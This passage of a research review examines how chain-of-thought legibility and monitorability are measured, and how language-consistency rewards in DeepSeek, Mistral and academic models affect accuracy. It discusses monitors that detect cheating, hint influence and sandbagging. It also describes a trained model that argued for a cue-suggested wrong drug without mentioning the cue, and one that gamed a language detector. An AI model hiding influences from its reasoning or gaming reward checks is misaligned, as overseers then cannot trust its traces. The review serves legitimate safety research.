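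Emmons and colleagues grade only correct solutions to hard problems, because a confused model writes confusing text and they didn't want to measure ability by accident. In an ablation, the constrained and unconstrained models will solve somewhat different problems, so the judge would grade different sets of traces. Comparing only the problems that both models solved would fix this. A capable judge can also fill in steps that a human reader couldn't. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability partly determines which steps a model may skip without losing marks, and they advise against using the scores as a training reward.

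Ratings by people would be the most direct evidence, but they are scarce, expensive, and dependent on the reader's expertise and patience. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) lists one earlier study that asked people whether traces were interpretable and two that used AI judges, one of which looked for meaningless text. Emmons and colleagues tested their judge on deliberately damaged text rather than against a panel of readers, so it is still unclear how closely the judge agrees with people about the text models actually produce.

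### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Roytburg and colleagues instead treat a trace as legible if a weaker model can make use of it, a test that requires no opinion about the text. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles. They then showed the beginning of each trace to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and had them finish the problem, repeating this with longer and longer portions of the trace.

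The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all these portions. For example, if their accuracy were 40% after a quarter of the trace, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% at the end, the score would be 62.5%. The actual steps were 2% of the trace. A second score measures how evenly the useful information is spread, so a trace that reveals the answer in its first sentence scores poorly.

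| Model | Accuracy | Rank on transfer utility | Rank on brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
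| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing models rank at the bottom for transfer utility. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate models apart from GPT-OSS-20B, rank first and third. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to −0.36. That interval is far too narrow for a correlation across 12 models. The ranks in the table give a correlation of only −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that legibility has a capability cost, because the models differ in many other ways.

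Length has a clearer relationship with the score, since longer traces tend to help the small models more (a correlation of 0.68). But length doesn't fully explain the score, because removing its effect statistically produced a ranking that still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. Leaving out the portions that already contained the answer also produced a similar ranking.

They also tested whether the score predicts how useful a trace is for oversight, by having small models judge whether the trace's answer was right. In mathematics, the small models wrongly rejected far fewer correct answers when the traces had high transfer utility, even after adjusting for length. In graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared after that adjustment, probably because a small model can check algebra but not a fact it never learned. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the high-scoring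 traces easier to read.

### What a monitor catches

OpenAI's measure of monitorability, g-mean², multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 300 programming tasks, and the monitor flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 20 of the other 200. The TPR is 0.8 and the TNR is 0.9, so their product, g-mean², is 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0, and one that flagged half the cases at random would score 0.25.

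Counting false alarms as well as detections can change the conclusion about a monitor's performance. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares open and implied attempts to sway a model. In one setting, the monitor's detection rate was 11 percentage points higher for open attempts than for implied ones, but g-mean² was only 0.01 higher because false alarms also increased.

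Many tests plant a hint in the question and check whether the monitor can detect that the hint influenced the answer. But the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. Then at least three quarters of the hinted answers are due to the hint. If the monitor detects an influence in 60% of the hinted answers, OpenAI's method divides 0.6 by 0.75 to get a true positive rate of 0.8. With true negative rates of 0.9 both with and without the hint, g-mean² is again 0.72.

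That calculation assumes that the hint caused every answer counted as a detection. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that it gives only an upper limit, and derives a lower one. In the example, up to 25 of the 60 points of detection could come from answers the model would have given without the hint. Removing them leaves 35 out of 75, a rate of 0.47, and lowers g-mean² to 0.42. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model to be easier to monitor, the upper limit on its score for one task rose by 12 points while the lower limit fell by 6.

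Small samples add noise. A hint that has no real effect will appear to have one about half the time, and the original method kept every question where this happened. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, introduces a method that uses 60% of the samples to choose questions and the rest to score them, and withholds the result if fewer than 10% of questions qualify. The original method had shown monitorability falling late in one training run on a test of deliberate underperformance, but under the new method too few questions qualified to tell whether it fell. The qualifying questions also differ from model to model, so an ablation may again compare two models on different questions.

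Other papers use the word "monitorability" for different quantities. The monitorability score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) is an adjusted detection rate with no penalty for false alarms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses the monitor's recall, the plain true positive rate. Ignoring false alarms is harmless when they are very rare, as they were in *Value Leakage* (2026), but a reader can't assume they are always that rare.

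### Why the scores disagree

The prompt that Emmons and colleagues wrote for their judge includes graded examples, all for a question in English about the longest side of a right triangle. The table adds the target word ratio each example would get if a program sorted its words by script.

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage | English word ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reasoning in German | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | At least 87% |
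| Only the formulas, all correct | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Undefined, as no words remain |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 100% |
| A story about clouds shaped like the numbers | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 100% |

The German trace gets the lowest score from the judge but a nearly perfect score on the word ratio, which it gets because German uses the Latin alphabet. A monitor that reads German could use it as easily as an English trace. GPT-OSS-120B shows a similar gap between measures on real problems, scoring 99.7% for legibility with Emmons and colleagues' judge but ranking 11th of 12 on transfer utility. Its sentences are easy to follow, but it probably leaves out steps that a small model needs. Transfer utility is therefore closer to coverage than to the kind of legibility the judge scores.

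Different measures can also give different results for the same training. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models to reason more briefly, across 15 settings. Faithfulness, measured by how much a trace helped another model predict answers to related questions, fell significantly in 11 of them. Yet g-mean² on a test of flattery never fell by more than 0.08. Much of the fall in faithfulness came from the models answering less consistently, which better wording in the trace could not have offset.

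On medical questions with a misleading cue, the heaviest shortening reduced g-mean² from 0.87 to 0.62 for one model. After the same training, another model argued on clinical grounds for the wrong drug that the cue had suggested, and never mentioned the cue. A legibility judge would have no reason to give that trace a lower score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between g-mean² and task performance during the training of two small models, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show whether monitorability has improved or worsened either.

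Two papers that each call a model "legible" may therefore have measured different things. Davies and Bearman say the lack of standard methods makes developers hard to compare. If researchers published their traces, others could rescore them with a different measure. Roytburg and colleagues have released theirs, but they had to leave out the leading commercial models, whose developers provide only summaries of the reasoning.

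## Language-consistency rewards in developers' own reports

DeepSeek and Mistral have both reported how a reward for reasoning in one language affected performance. DeepSeek trained a small model with and without the reward and found a slight loss on programming problems. Mistral reported no loss, but its ablations don't include a run without the reward. Both companies used the reward mainly for their users' benefit. DeepSeek wanted R1's reasoning to be pleasant to read, and Mistral considered mixed-language reasoning coherent but undesirable for users.

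### How the rewards work

DeepSeek added the share of reasoning words in the target language directly to the rest of the reward. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earned 1 for correctness, so it earned 1.9 in total if 90% of the words in its reasoning were in the target language. DeepSeek used the language reward in both of R1's reinforcement learning stages, on reasoning problems and on general requests.

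Mistral's reward in *Magistral* adds 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for passing the fastText language check, and 0.1 for the right format. An output in the wrong format earns nothing, and the program doesn't grade it further. Outputs that approach the length limit lose up to 0.1. The table leaves out this length penalty and DeepSeek's format reward.

| Output | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in the target language | 2.0 | 1.1 |
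| Correct, all in another language | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, all in the target language | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, all in another language | 0 | 0.1 |

DeepSeek's scheme gives a correct answer reached in the wrong language no more reward than a wrong answer in the right one. Mistral's scheme rewards correctness nine times as much as language consistency. Other things being equal, Mistral's reward should therefore reduce accuracy less, but it also gives the model a weaker incentive to stay in one language.

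GRPO, the training method both companies used, complicates this comparison because it scores each answer only relative to the others in its group. Suppose DeepSeek's model writes 16 answers to a hard question and gets 4 right. All the answers are entirely in the target language except two of the correct ones, which are 80% in it. The advantages are then about +1.97 for the single-language correct answers, +1.46 for the mixed-language ones and −0.57 for the wrong ones. Training still reinforces the mixed-language answers, but less strongly than the correct answers in a single language.

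Now suppose that all 16 answers to an easy question are correct, with half 100% in the target language and half 98%. Without the language reward, the model would learn nothing from this question. With it, the advantages are +1 and −1, because R1's version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, however small that is. A 2-point difference in word share now produces a gap of 2.0 in advantage, whereas a 20-point difference between correct answers to the hard question produced a gap of only 0.5. The same happens on questions the model never gets right, so training favors the target language before the model has found a solution in any language. The language reward can therefore influence training much more than its nominal weight of 1 suggests. Mistral divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch that covers many questions, so small differences within one group stay small.

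Another weakness of Mistral's yes-or-no check is that a model can pass it without really complying. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a model that had a reward based on a similar check and a second reward for matching its own English reasoning. M-Thinker often produced poor reasoning that was nominally in the target language but full of English and Chinese words. It had apparently learned to write just enough of the target language to satisfy the detector. Magistral had less incentive to do this because it had no reward for matching English reasoning, but a model that reasons better in English has some incentive whenever it is also rewarded for correct answers.

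### DeepSeek's ablation

DeepSeek describes its ablation in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It ran the ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rather than on R1 itself. This smaller model has about a hundredth of R1's 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made it by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on training data produced for R1.

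DeepSeek trained two versions of this model with reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps each, one with the language reward and one without. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward but gradually declined without it. The two versions scored comparably on AIME, but the one trained with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems.

DeepSeek gives no figure for the loss, but its chart axes roughly limit how large it could be. The consistency axis runs from 86% to 100%, so consistency probably fell by no more than 14 points in the model trained without the reward. The LiveCodeBench axis runs from 38% to 50% and the AIME axis from 45% to 62.5%. Each range covers both the improvement during training and any gap between the two runs, so the gap on LiveCodeBench is less than 12 points, and presumably far less if DeepSeek calls it slight.

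A slight loss could also be due to chance. DeepSeek doesn't mention repeating either run. If repeated runs typically differ by 1 or 2 points, as in the experiments described earlier, one run with the reward and one without can easily differ by that much even if the reward has no effect. A gap that persists over thousands of steps is unlikely to be just test noise, but the same chance variation in training can affect many checkpoints of a run, so they can't replace a second run.

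The AIME result is no more conclusive. For its main results, DeepSeek averages 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems. Even if it did the same here, random variation in the answers alone would give the difference between the two models' scores a standard error of about 1.3 points, assuming that problem difficulty is evenly spread. "Comparable" scores are therefore consistent with a loss of a point or two in mathematics.

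An ablation on R1 would have been affordable. DeepSeek estimates that training R1 took 41,000 GPU-hours, or about $82,000, not counting the base model and the training data. Training a second version without the language-consistency reward should have cost about the same. The comparison would still have relied on a single pair of runs, but it would have shown whether the performance loss at full size was close to the loss in the small model.

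### Why the ablation tests only a small change

The model in the ablation had learned to write readable reasoning before the experiment began. R1's training started with a few thousand example solutions. To prepare them, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's reasoning and discarded anything with a wrong answer, repetition or mixed languages. It then instructed its DeepSeek-V3 model to polish the rest and translate the reasoning into the language of the question. People rewrote some of the examples in a more conversational style, and a model produced versions that imitated theirs, which people then checked.

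The supplement states that the ablation model used the same starting data as R1. Its section on distillation describes a much larger set of 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them for reasoning. DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples with a version of R1 that it had already trained with the language reward, and again removed any that mixed languages. Whichever set the ablation used, the "unconstrained" model had learned from text that DeepSeek selected for being in one language.

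The experiment is still a fair test of adding the reward at that point in training, since both runs started from the same model. But it can't detect any capability lost through the filtering and translation, because that loss would affect both runs equally. The model trained without the reward also had only about 5,000 steps to develop useful language mixing, starting from data that contained little or none. R1-Zero, which started without such data, trained for 10,400 steps.

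The change in consistency was small too. In the Ukrainian experiment, the constrained and unconstrained models differed by 81 points in the share of words in the target language. In DeepSeek's, the difference was probably 14 points at most. A loss of 1 point of accuracy over those 14 points would be 0.07 points of accuracy per point of word share, the same average rate as for the Ukrainian model on grade-school problems. A slight total loss therefore doesn't show that the loss per point of consistency is low, and it is little help in predicting how much accuracy a developer would lose by reversing a complete change of language.

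DeepSeek also tested the reward where it was likely to reduce performance least. All of R1's reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English, the two languages that dominated its base model's training data, and AIME and LiveCodeBench are in English. A model that already reasons best in English loses little performance by staying in English. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that R1 may switch to English when a question is in a third language. The trade-off between accuracy and language consistency can be sharper for such questions. In an academic ablation, *Think Natively* (2025) found that removing the language reward raised accuracy but led the model to answer every question in English.

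It isn't clear why the reward would hurt programming but not mathematics. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether code counts as words. If variable names and commands count as English, the reward would discourage a model from drafting code while it reasons about a problem posed in Chinese, which would hurt programming most. This is a guess, and the difference between the two subjects may be noise. Later papers have nevertheless cited the result as a sign that mixing languages helps models reason.

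### Scores at each stage of R1's training

DeepSeek also published scores for R1-Zero and several intermediate versions of R1, which may seem to offer a way to estimate the cost at full size. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no language constraint. Dev1 is the same base model after fine-tuning on the readable examples, and Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward. The final R1 went through another round of both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students.

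| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

Dev2 is 3.9 points behind R1-Zero on AIME, 14.2 behind on CNMO and 5.1 behind on GPQA, but 13.5 points ahead on LiveCodeBench. This is the reverse of the pattern in the ablation, where programming performance fell and mathematics performance didn't. If the language reward explained both sets of results, it would have to help programming in the large model and hurt it in the small one.

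The more likely explanation is that R1-Zero and Dev2 differ in too many other ways. They started reinforcement learning from different models. DeepSeek also raised R1-Zero's output limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, which made its performance jump. The stage that produced Dev2 kept the lower limit. Dev1's low scores are even less informative about how readability affects performance, because Dev1 had received no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small number of training examples.

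Despite its additional training, the final R1 still scores 9.3 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points below it on GPQA. These gaps might be partly due to readable reasoning, or to the broader training that made R1 better at writing and following instructions, but the results in the table can't separate the two.

### Mistral's claim

In Mistral's preliminary experiments, models trained without a language constraint often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. To prevent this, Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and added the language reward. It also instructed the model in the system prompt to write its thoughts and summary in the language of the task. According to Mistral, these changes made the model follow the user's language closely "while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks". The model could also reason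 in languages outside the translated set.

Mistral gives no scores for the preliminary models, so there is no baseline for the maintained performance. Its ablations cover the choice of subjects, training by reinforcement learning instead of on another model's reasoning, batch sizes and ways of normalizing the advantage, but not the language reward. Mistral did test another change to its reward, which gave partial credit to programs that passed some of their tests. This lowered the LiveCodeBench score of a 24-billion-parameter model by 2% after 250 steps. Mistral could just as feasibly have tested the language reward at the same scale.

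The closest thing to evidence is the scores of Magistral Medium, the larger of Mistral's two models, on translated versions of AIME 2024. The model reasoned and answered in the language of the question throughout.

| Language | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| English | 73.6% |
| Spanish | 69.3% |
| French | 68.5% |
| German | 66.8% |
| Italian | 66.7% |
| Russian | 65.0% |
| Chinese | 63.7% |

The translated scores are 4.3 to 9.9 points below the English score, a difference of one to three problems out of 30. If Mistral averaged 64 attempts per problem, as it did for its main AIME results, random variation in the answers would give each gap a standard error of at most about 1.5 points. The drop is therefore probably real, at least on these 30 problems. Mistral suggests that constraining the language of reasoning may have caused it.

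But the scores compare one model's results in different languages, so they don't measure the capability cost as defined earlier. Measuring that cost requires comparing two models on the same French questions, one free to reason in English and the other trained to reason in French. Even the first model would probably show some of the drop, because it might misread a French question or the translation might contain mistakes.

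Mistral notes that Magistral Medium's drop in other languages is roughly similar to that of its base model, Mistral Medium 3. This suggests that much of the weakness in those languages was there before the language reward, but the comparison is hard to interpret without the base model's translated scores, because "similar" could mean the same number of points or the same proportion. Magistral Medium's average drop is 6.9 points, or 9% of its English score. Mistral Medium 3 scored only 26.8% in English, so a 6.9-point drop would be about 26% of its score.

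Mistral's claim of maintained performance may still be right for English. Most of its training problems and its main benchmarks remained in English, so the reward mostly reinforced the use of a language the model already reasoned well in. The scores on translated problems do not rule out a loss of several points for users who write in other languages.

### The language reward in later DeepSeek models

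DeepSeek continued to use a language-consistency reward after R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists one for reasoning and agent tasks, alongside a reward for correct results and a length penalty. The description of the training method does not give the weight of the language-consistency reward or report an ablation.

The result of the R1 ablation may not apply to V3.2, even if the reward is unchanged, because DeepSeek stopped dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. On the easy question described above, where half of the answers are 100% in the target language and half are 98%, the advantages would now be +0.01 and −0.01 instead of +1 and −1. Trivial differences in wording no longer count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so the reward should interfere less with learning. It may also be less effective at preventing small lapses.

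DeepSeek reports another way to preserve language consistency during reinforcement learning, using two steps together in V3.2's training. The first is to generate training answers with top-p sampling, which restricts the model at each step to the most probable tokens, for example those that together account for 95% of the probability. The second is to record which tokens this rule excluded and exclude them again when updating the model. This probably works because a switch of language often begins with an improbable token, and if sampling excludes that token, training can't reinforce the switch.

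Keeping reasoning in one language can conflict with leaving it unrewarded. Restricting the choice of tokens might let a developer do both, because it doesn't require a reward computed from the chain of thought. The restriction could itself reduce capability, since an improbable token can also start an unusual but useful idea. DeepSeek used the restriction together with the language reward and doesn't report how either affected accuracy.

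Developers have loosened the penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, an older limit on how far its wording can drift. DeepSeek found that in subjects such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all can improve performance. Mistral dropped the penalty entirely because its models moved far from the reference anyway, and it didn't think keeping a copy justified the computation. The improvement DeepSeek found may have nothing to do with freedom of wording, because the penalty restricts everything the model writes, including its choice of method.

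*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes the cost of a language reward even harder to measure. DeepSeek adapted V3.2's methods to train specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and its account of this stage mentions length penalties but no language reward. It then replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigns to each token.

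If those specialists reason in one language, the final model will tend to do the same even without a language reward. An experiment that added or removed the reward only at the end would then show little difference. The R1 ablation may have understated the capability loss for a similar reason, because it started from a model trained on filtered text. To measure the full loss, DeepSeek would have to retrain the specialists without the constraint and then repeat the distillation.

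## Training models to reason in the user's language

The Ukrainian experiment described earlier is one of a set in which academic researchers trained small models on problems translated from English. When the reward depended only on correct answers, some of these models switched from reasoning in the language of the question to reasoning almost entirely in English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* calls this "cross-lingual collapse".

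### Accuracy and English rise together

The main experiments used three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. OLMo-2-1B was trained mostly on English text, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B are multilingual. The researchers had GPT-4o translate GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, into five languages. They then trained a separate copy of each model in each language with GRPO. The table shows the two multilingual models before and after training.

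| Language | Llama accuracy | Llama target word ratio | Qwen accuracy | Qwen target word ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 62.1% → 63.4% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Japanese | 56.0% → 62.6% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 35.6% → 43.1% | 96.5% → 95.8% |
| Korean | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 42.2% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
| Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
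| Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

OLMo collapsed in all five languages and gained between 27 and 45 points of accuracy. The multilingual models collapsed in one language each, Llama in Ukrainian and Qwen in Thai. The paper links collapse to how little of a language was in the pre-training data, and Thai and Ukrainian are the scarcest of the five. But Llama kept reasoning in Thai and Qwen in Ukrainian, so scarcity can't fully explain collapse. Models can also make large gains without collapsing. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while writing 84% of its words in Thai, almost as much as the 17.1 points it gained in Ukrainian, where it switched to English.

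Using a lower sampling temperature to keep Llama's reasoning mostly in Ukrainian lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 5.3 points. On the harder MATH500 problems, accuracy was 10.2 points lower, at 37.4% instead of 47.6%. A lower temperature makes the model's attempts more alike, which gives it fewer chances to discover a good method in any language. Less exploration may therefore explain some of the lost accuracy on both tests.

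### How English takes over

Suppose Llama writes 16 answers to a Ukrainian problem, 14 in Ukrainian and 2 in English. Seven of the Ukrainian answers and both English ones are correct. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.88 and each wrong one −1.13, so the English answers average +0.88 and the Ukrainian ones −0.13. Training therefore makes English answers more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

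A simplified model shows why the switch can be sudden. Let $e$ be the share of attempts in English, and let $p_E$ and $p_U$ be the success rates in English and Ukrainian. If training changes the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to that share and its average advantage, then

$$\frac{de}{dt} \propto e(1-e)(p_E - p_U)$$

When English makes up 1% of attempts, its share grows about 25 times more slowly than when it makes up half. Llama's training fits this pattern. Its Ukrainian word ratio fell sharply between roughly steps 100 and 250, while its accuracy rose sharply.

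The formula also implies that a model that almost never uses English may never learn to switch to it, even when English works better. Qwen's results are consistent with this. Before training, its accuracy was similar in Thai and Ukrainian, but English made up 9.4% of its words on Thai problems and only 0.7% on Ukrainian ones. During training, it switched to English on the Thai problems but kept reasoning in Ukrainian on the Ukrainian ones, where it ended up 29 points less accurate. Llama also switched to English on problems in the language where its starting share of English was highest, at 16% of words, although an appendix table in the paper implies a much lower starting share.

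Harder problems can trigger a collapse by widening the difference between $p_E$ and $p_U$. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K alone, Qwen scored 27.1% on MATH500 and wrote 86.5% of its words in Korean. With about 7,000 harder problems added to the training data, its score rose to 46.7% and the Korean ratio fell to 2.1%. On GSM8K, which is easier, the Korean ratio fell almost as far, from 94.0% to 14.5%, but accuracy rose only from 43.1% to 47.5%.

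The 19.6-point gain on MATH500 overstates the benefit of English, because training on harder problems also improves the model's mathematics. When Qwen was fine-tuned on worked solutions translated into Korean, adding the harder problems raised its MATH500 score from 24.0% to 30.9%, while its reasoning stayed about 94% Korean. If the harder problems add a similar 7 points in reinforcement learning, the switch to English accounts for roughly 13. The paper does not include a run on the harder problems with a language reward, which would have measured this directly.

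### What it costs to prevent the switch

The researchers tried other ways to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian. One reward added half the target word ratio to the correctness score. Another added a flat 0.5 if at least half of the words were Ukrainian. They also tried replacing mostly English answers with new samples, and training on a mix of Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems.

| Llama-3.2-3B on Ukrainian GSM8K | Accuracy | Target word ratio |
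|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Lower temperature (0.8) | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Top-p sampling (0.8) | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Discarding mostly English answers | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Four-language training mix | 63.5% | 79.6% |
| Reward for the word ratio | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Reward for passing a threshold | 62.1% | 85.0% |

Getting the model to reason in Ukrainian lowered its score by 5.3 to 8.8 points, depending on the method. Rewarding the word ratio lowered the score by 8.4 points, 3.1 more than lowering the temperature did, for practically the same amount of Ukrainian. Unless that difference is noise between single runs, more than a third of the 8.4-point drop comes from the method rather than from reasoning in Ukrainian. Discarding English answers did better than either reward and did not change the reward for correct answers, but it uses extra computation on answers the model never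 learns from.

Outside mathematics, the evidence is thin. The researchers tested the Korean-trained Qwen models on Global MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model trained on GSM8K alone scored 31.5%, and a version with a language reward scored 31.0%. The version trained on harder problems, which had collapsed, scored 33.4%. The paper presents this as the same trade-off in a new domain. But guessing would score 25%, and the test would need about 8,600 questions to bring the standard error of a score near 31% down to half a point, the gap between the first two models. The language reward also had little effect on language, raising the share of Korean words only from 71.6% to 75.2%.

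### M-Thinker and a second round of training

Later work reports that the trade-off can shrink or disappear. How far this holds depends on what each paper compares its model with.

M-Thinker, the model from *Think Natively*, is trained using its own English solutions as a reference. DeepSeek-V3 lists the key intermediate results in an English solution and counts how many reappear in the model's reasoning in the other language. If 8 out of 10 do, the alignment score is 0.8, and a correct answer in the right language gets a reward of 1.8. An incorrect answer in the right language gets 0. An answer in the wrong language, such as English, gets −1 even if it is correct.

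The researchers started from versions of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen models and from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They trained each in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. To measure the loss in capability, they used a baseline with the same starting point and first-round data but a reward for accuracy alone. The baseline reasoned in English for all five languages, and so did the smallest model when trained with the reward weights Mistral used. The table shows average accuracy across the five languages on MMATH, a set of 374 translated mathematics problems.

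| Starting model | Accuracy reward only | M-Thinker, one round | M-Thinker, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.0% | 35.6% | 42.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 57.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.0% | 71.6% | Not run |

After equal amounts of reinforcement learning, M-Thinker trailed the baseline by 14.4, 8.8 and 5.4 points. A second round narrowed the gap to 7.3 points for the 1.5B model and 2.3 for the 7B model. Averaged over all ten languages in the test, including English, the 7B model scored 65.0%, compared with 65.4% for the baseline. But the baseline had no second round, and M-Thinker's second round also used newly selected problems and raised the length limit from 16,384 tokens to 24,000.

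The second round of training raised M-Thinker's scores on English questions by 3.8 points for the 7B model and 1.5 for the 1.5B model. This gives a rough idea of how much the baselines, which reason in English anyway, might have gained from the same training. If they had improved by the same amounts, M-Thinker would still trail them by about 6 and 9 points in the five training languages. The extra training would then have closed about a third of the gap.

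The alignment reward contributed less than its prominence in the paper suggests. In the 1.5B model, it raised average accuracy after one round from 35.8% to 39.9%. In the 7B model, the average was 58.8% without it and 58.9% with it, so nearly all of that model's later improvement came with the second round. The reward also takes a lot of compute, since the judge occupied 16 GPUs in addition to the 64 used for training.

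These scores are noisier than 374 problems in ten languages would suggest, because MMATH averages its subsets equally, which gives 63 competition problems at least two thirds of the weight. The researchers also picked the best of about two dozen checkpoints, apparently by their test scores, which inflates every trained model's results somewhat. The language figures depend on an automatic detector. When people read a sample of the final models' answers, they found mixed languages in 29% of those from the 1.5B model and 7% of those from the 7B model.

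### Hints and small supervised sets

A model that is weak in a language rarely produces a correct solution in it, so training has little to reinforce. *LANG* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with hints. At first the model receives a complete solution, written by DeepSeek-R1 and translated into the language of the question. The hint then shrinks to nothing during training, sooner for languages in which the model already succeeds. When the researchers kept the full hints throughout, the model came to depend on them, and the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 28.6% to 10.1%.

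The results below are for two Qwen2.5 models, with correct answers counted regardless of language. PolyMath, a second multilingual test, gives more weight to harder problems.

| Model and test | GRPO | GRPO with language reward | LANG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMATH | 19.0% | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 7B, MMATH | 28.9% | 26.7% | 29.4% |
| 3B, PolyMath | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 7B, PolyMath | 14.5% | 14.5% | 15.9% |

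An ordinary language reward lowered scores by 1.2 and 2.2 points on MMATH but did not lower them on PolyMath. LANG matched or beat unconstrained training in three of the four comparisons, but the LANG model had seen DeepSeek-R1's solutions as hints during reinforcement learning and the unconstrained model had not. The right baseline is a model trained with the same hints and no language reward. Fan and colleagues trained one, but in their ablation they report only the share of its answers that were both correct and in the right language, not the share that were correct in any language. The reported share was 3.1% on MMATH because the model had drifted into English. The teacher's strength seems to matter little, since hints from the weaker GPT-4o-mini worked about as well.

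The paper's headline gain of 24.1% on MMATH is a relative improvement over GRPO with a language reward, although the introduction describes it as an improvement over plain GRPO. It is an average across four models, and most of it comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 10.5% before training, 6.5% after GRPO with the language reward and 11.5% after LANG. LANG's relative gain on that model was 77%, but over a baseline that training had made worse. For the three Qwen models, the relative gains were between 5% and 9%.

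Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) used a less resource-intensive method in *Budget Alignment*, an article they describe as late-stage work in progress. They fine-tuned the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on only 817 worked solutions in several languages. They then applied GRPO on translated mathematics problems, with rewards of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.2 for reasoning in the right language and 0.2 for format. The first step alone brought language consistency to about 99% in French and Spanish and around 90% in Japanese.

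The final model was better than the original on both accuracy and language in 9 of 12 combinations of language and test. On college mathematics in French, for example, the chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct rose from 76% to 98%. But the original model had neither stage of training, and the article describes no model that had the same training but could reason in any language. The results therefore show that a model can improve while it learns to reason in French, but they don't rule out that reasoning in French lowers accuracy. After the supervised stage, accuracy was in most cases still lower than when the model reasoned in English.

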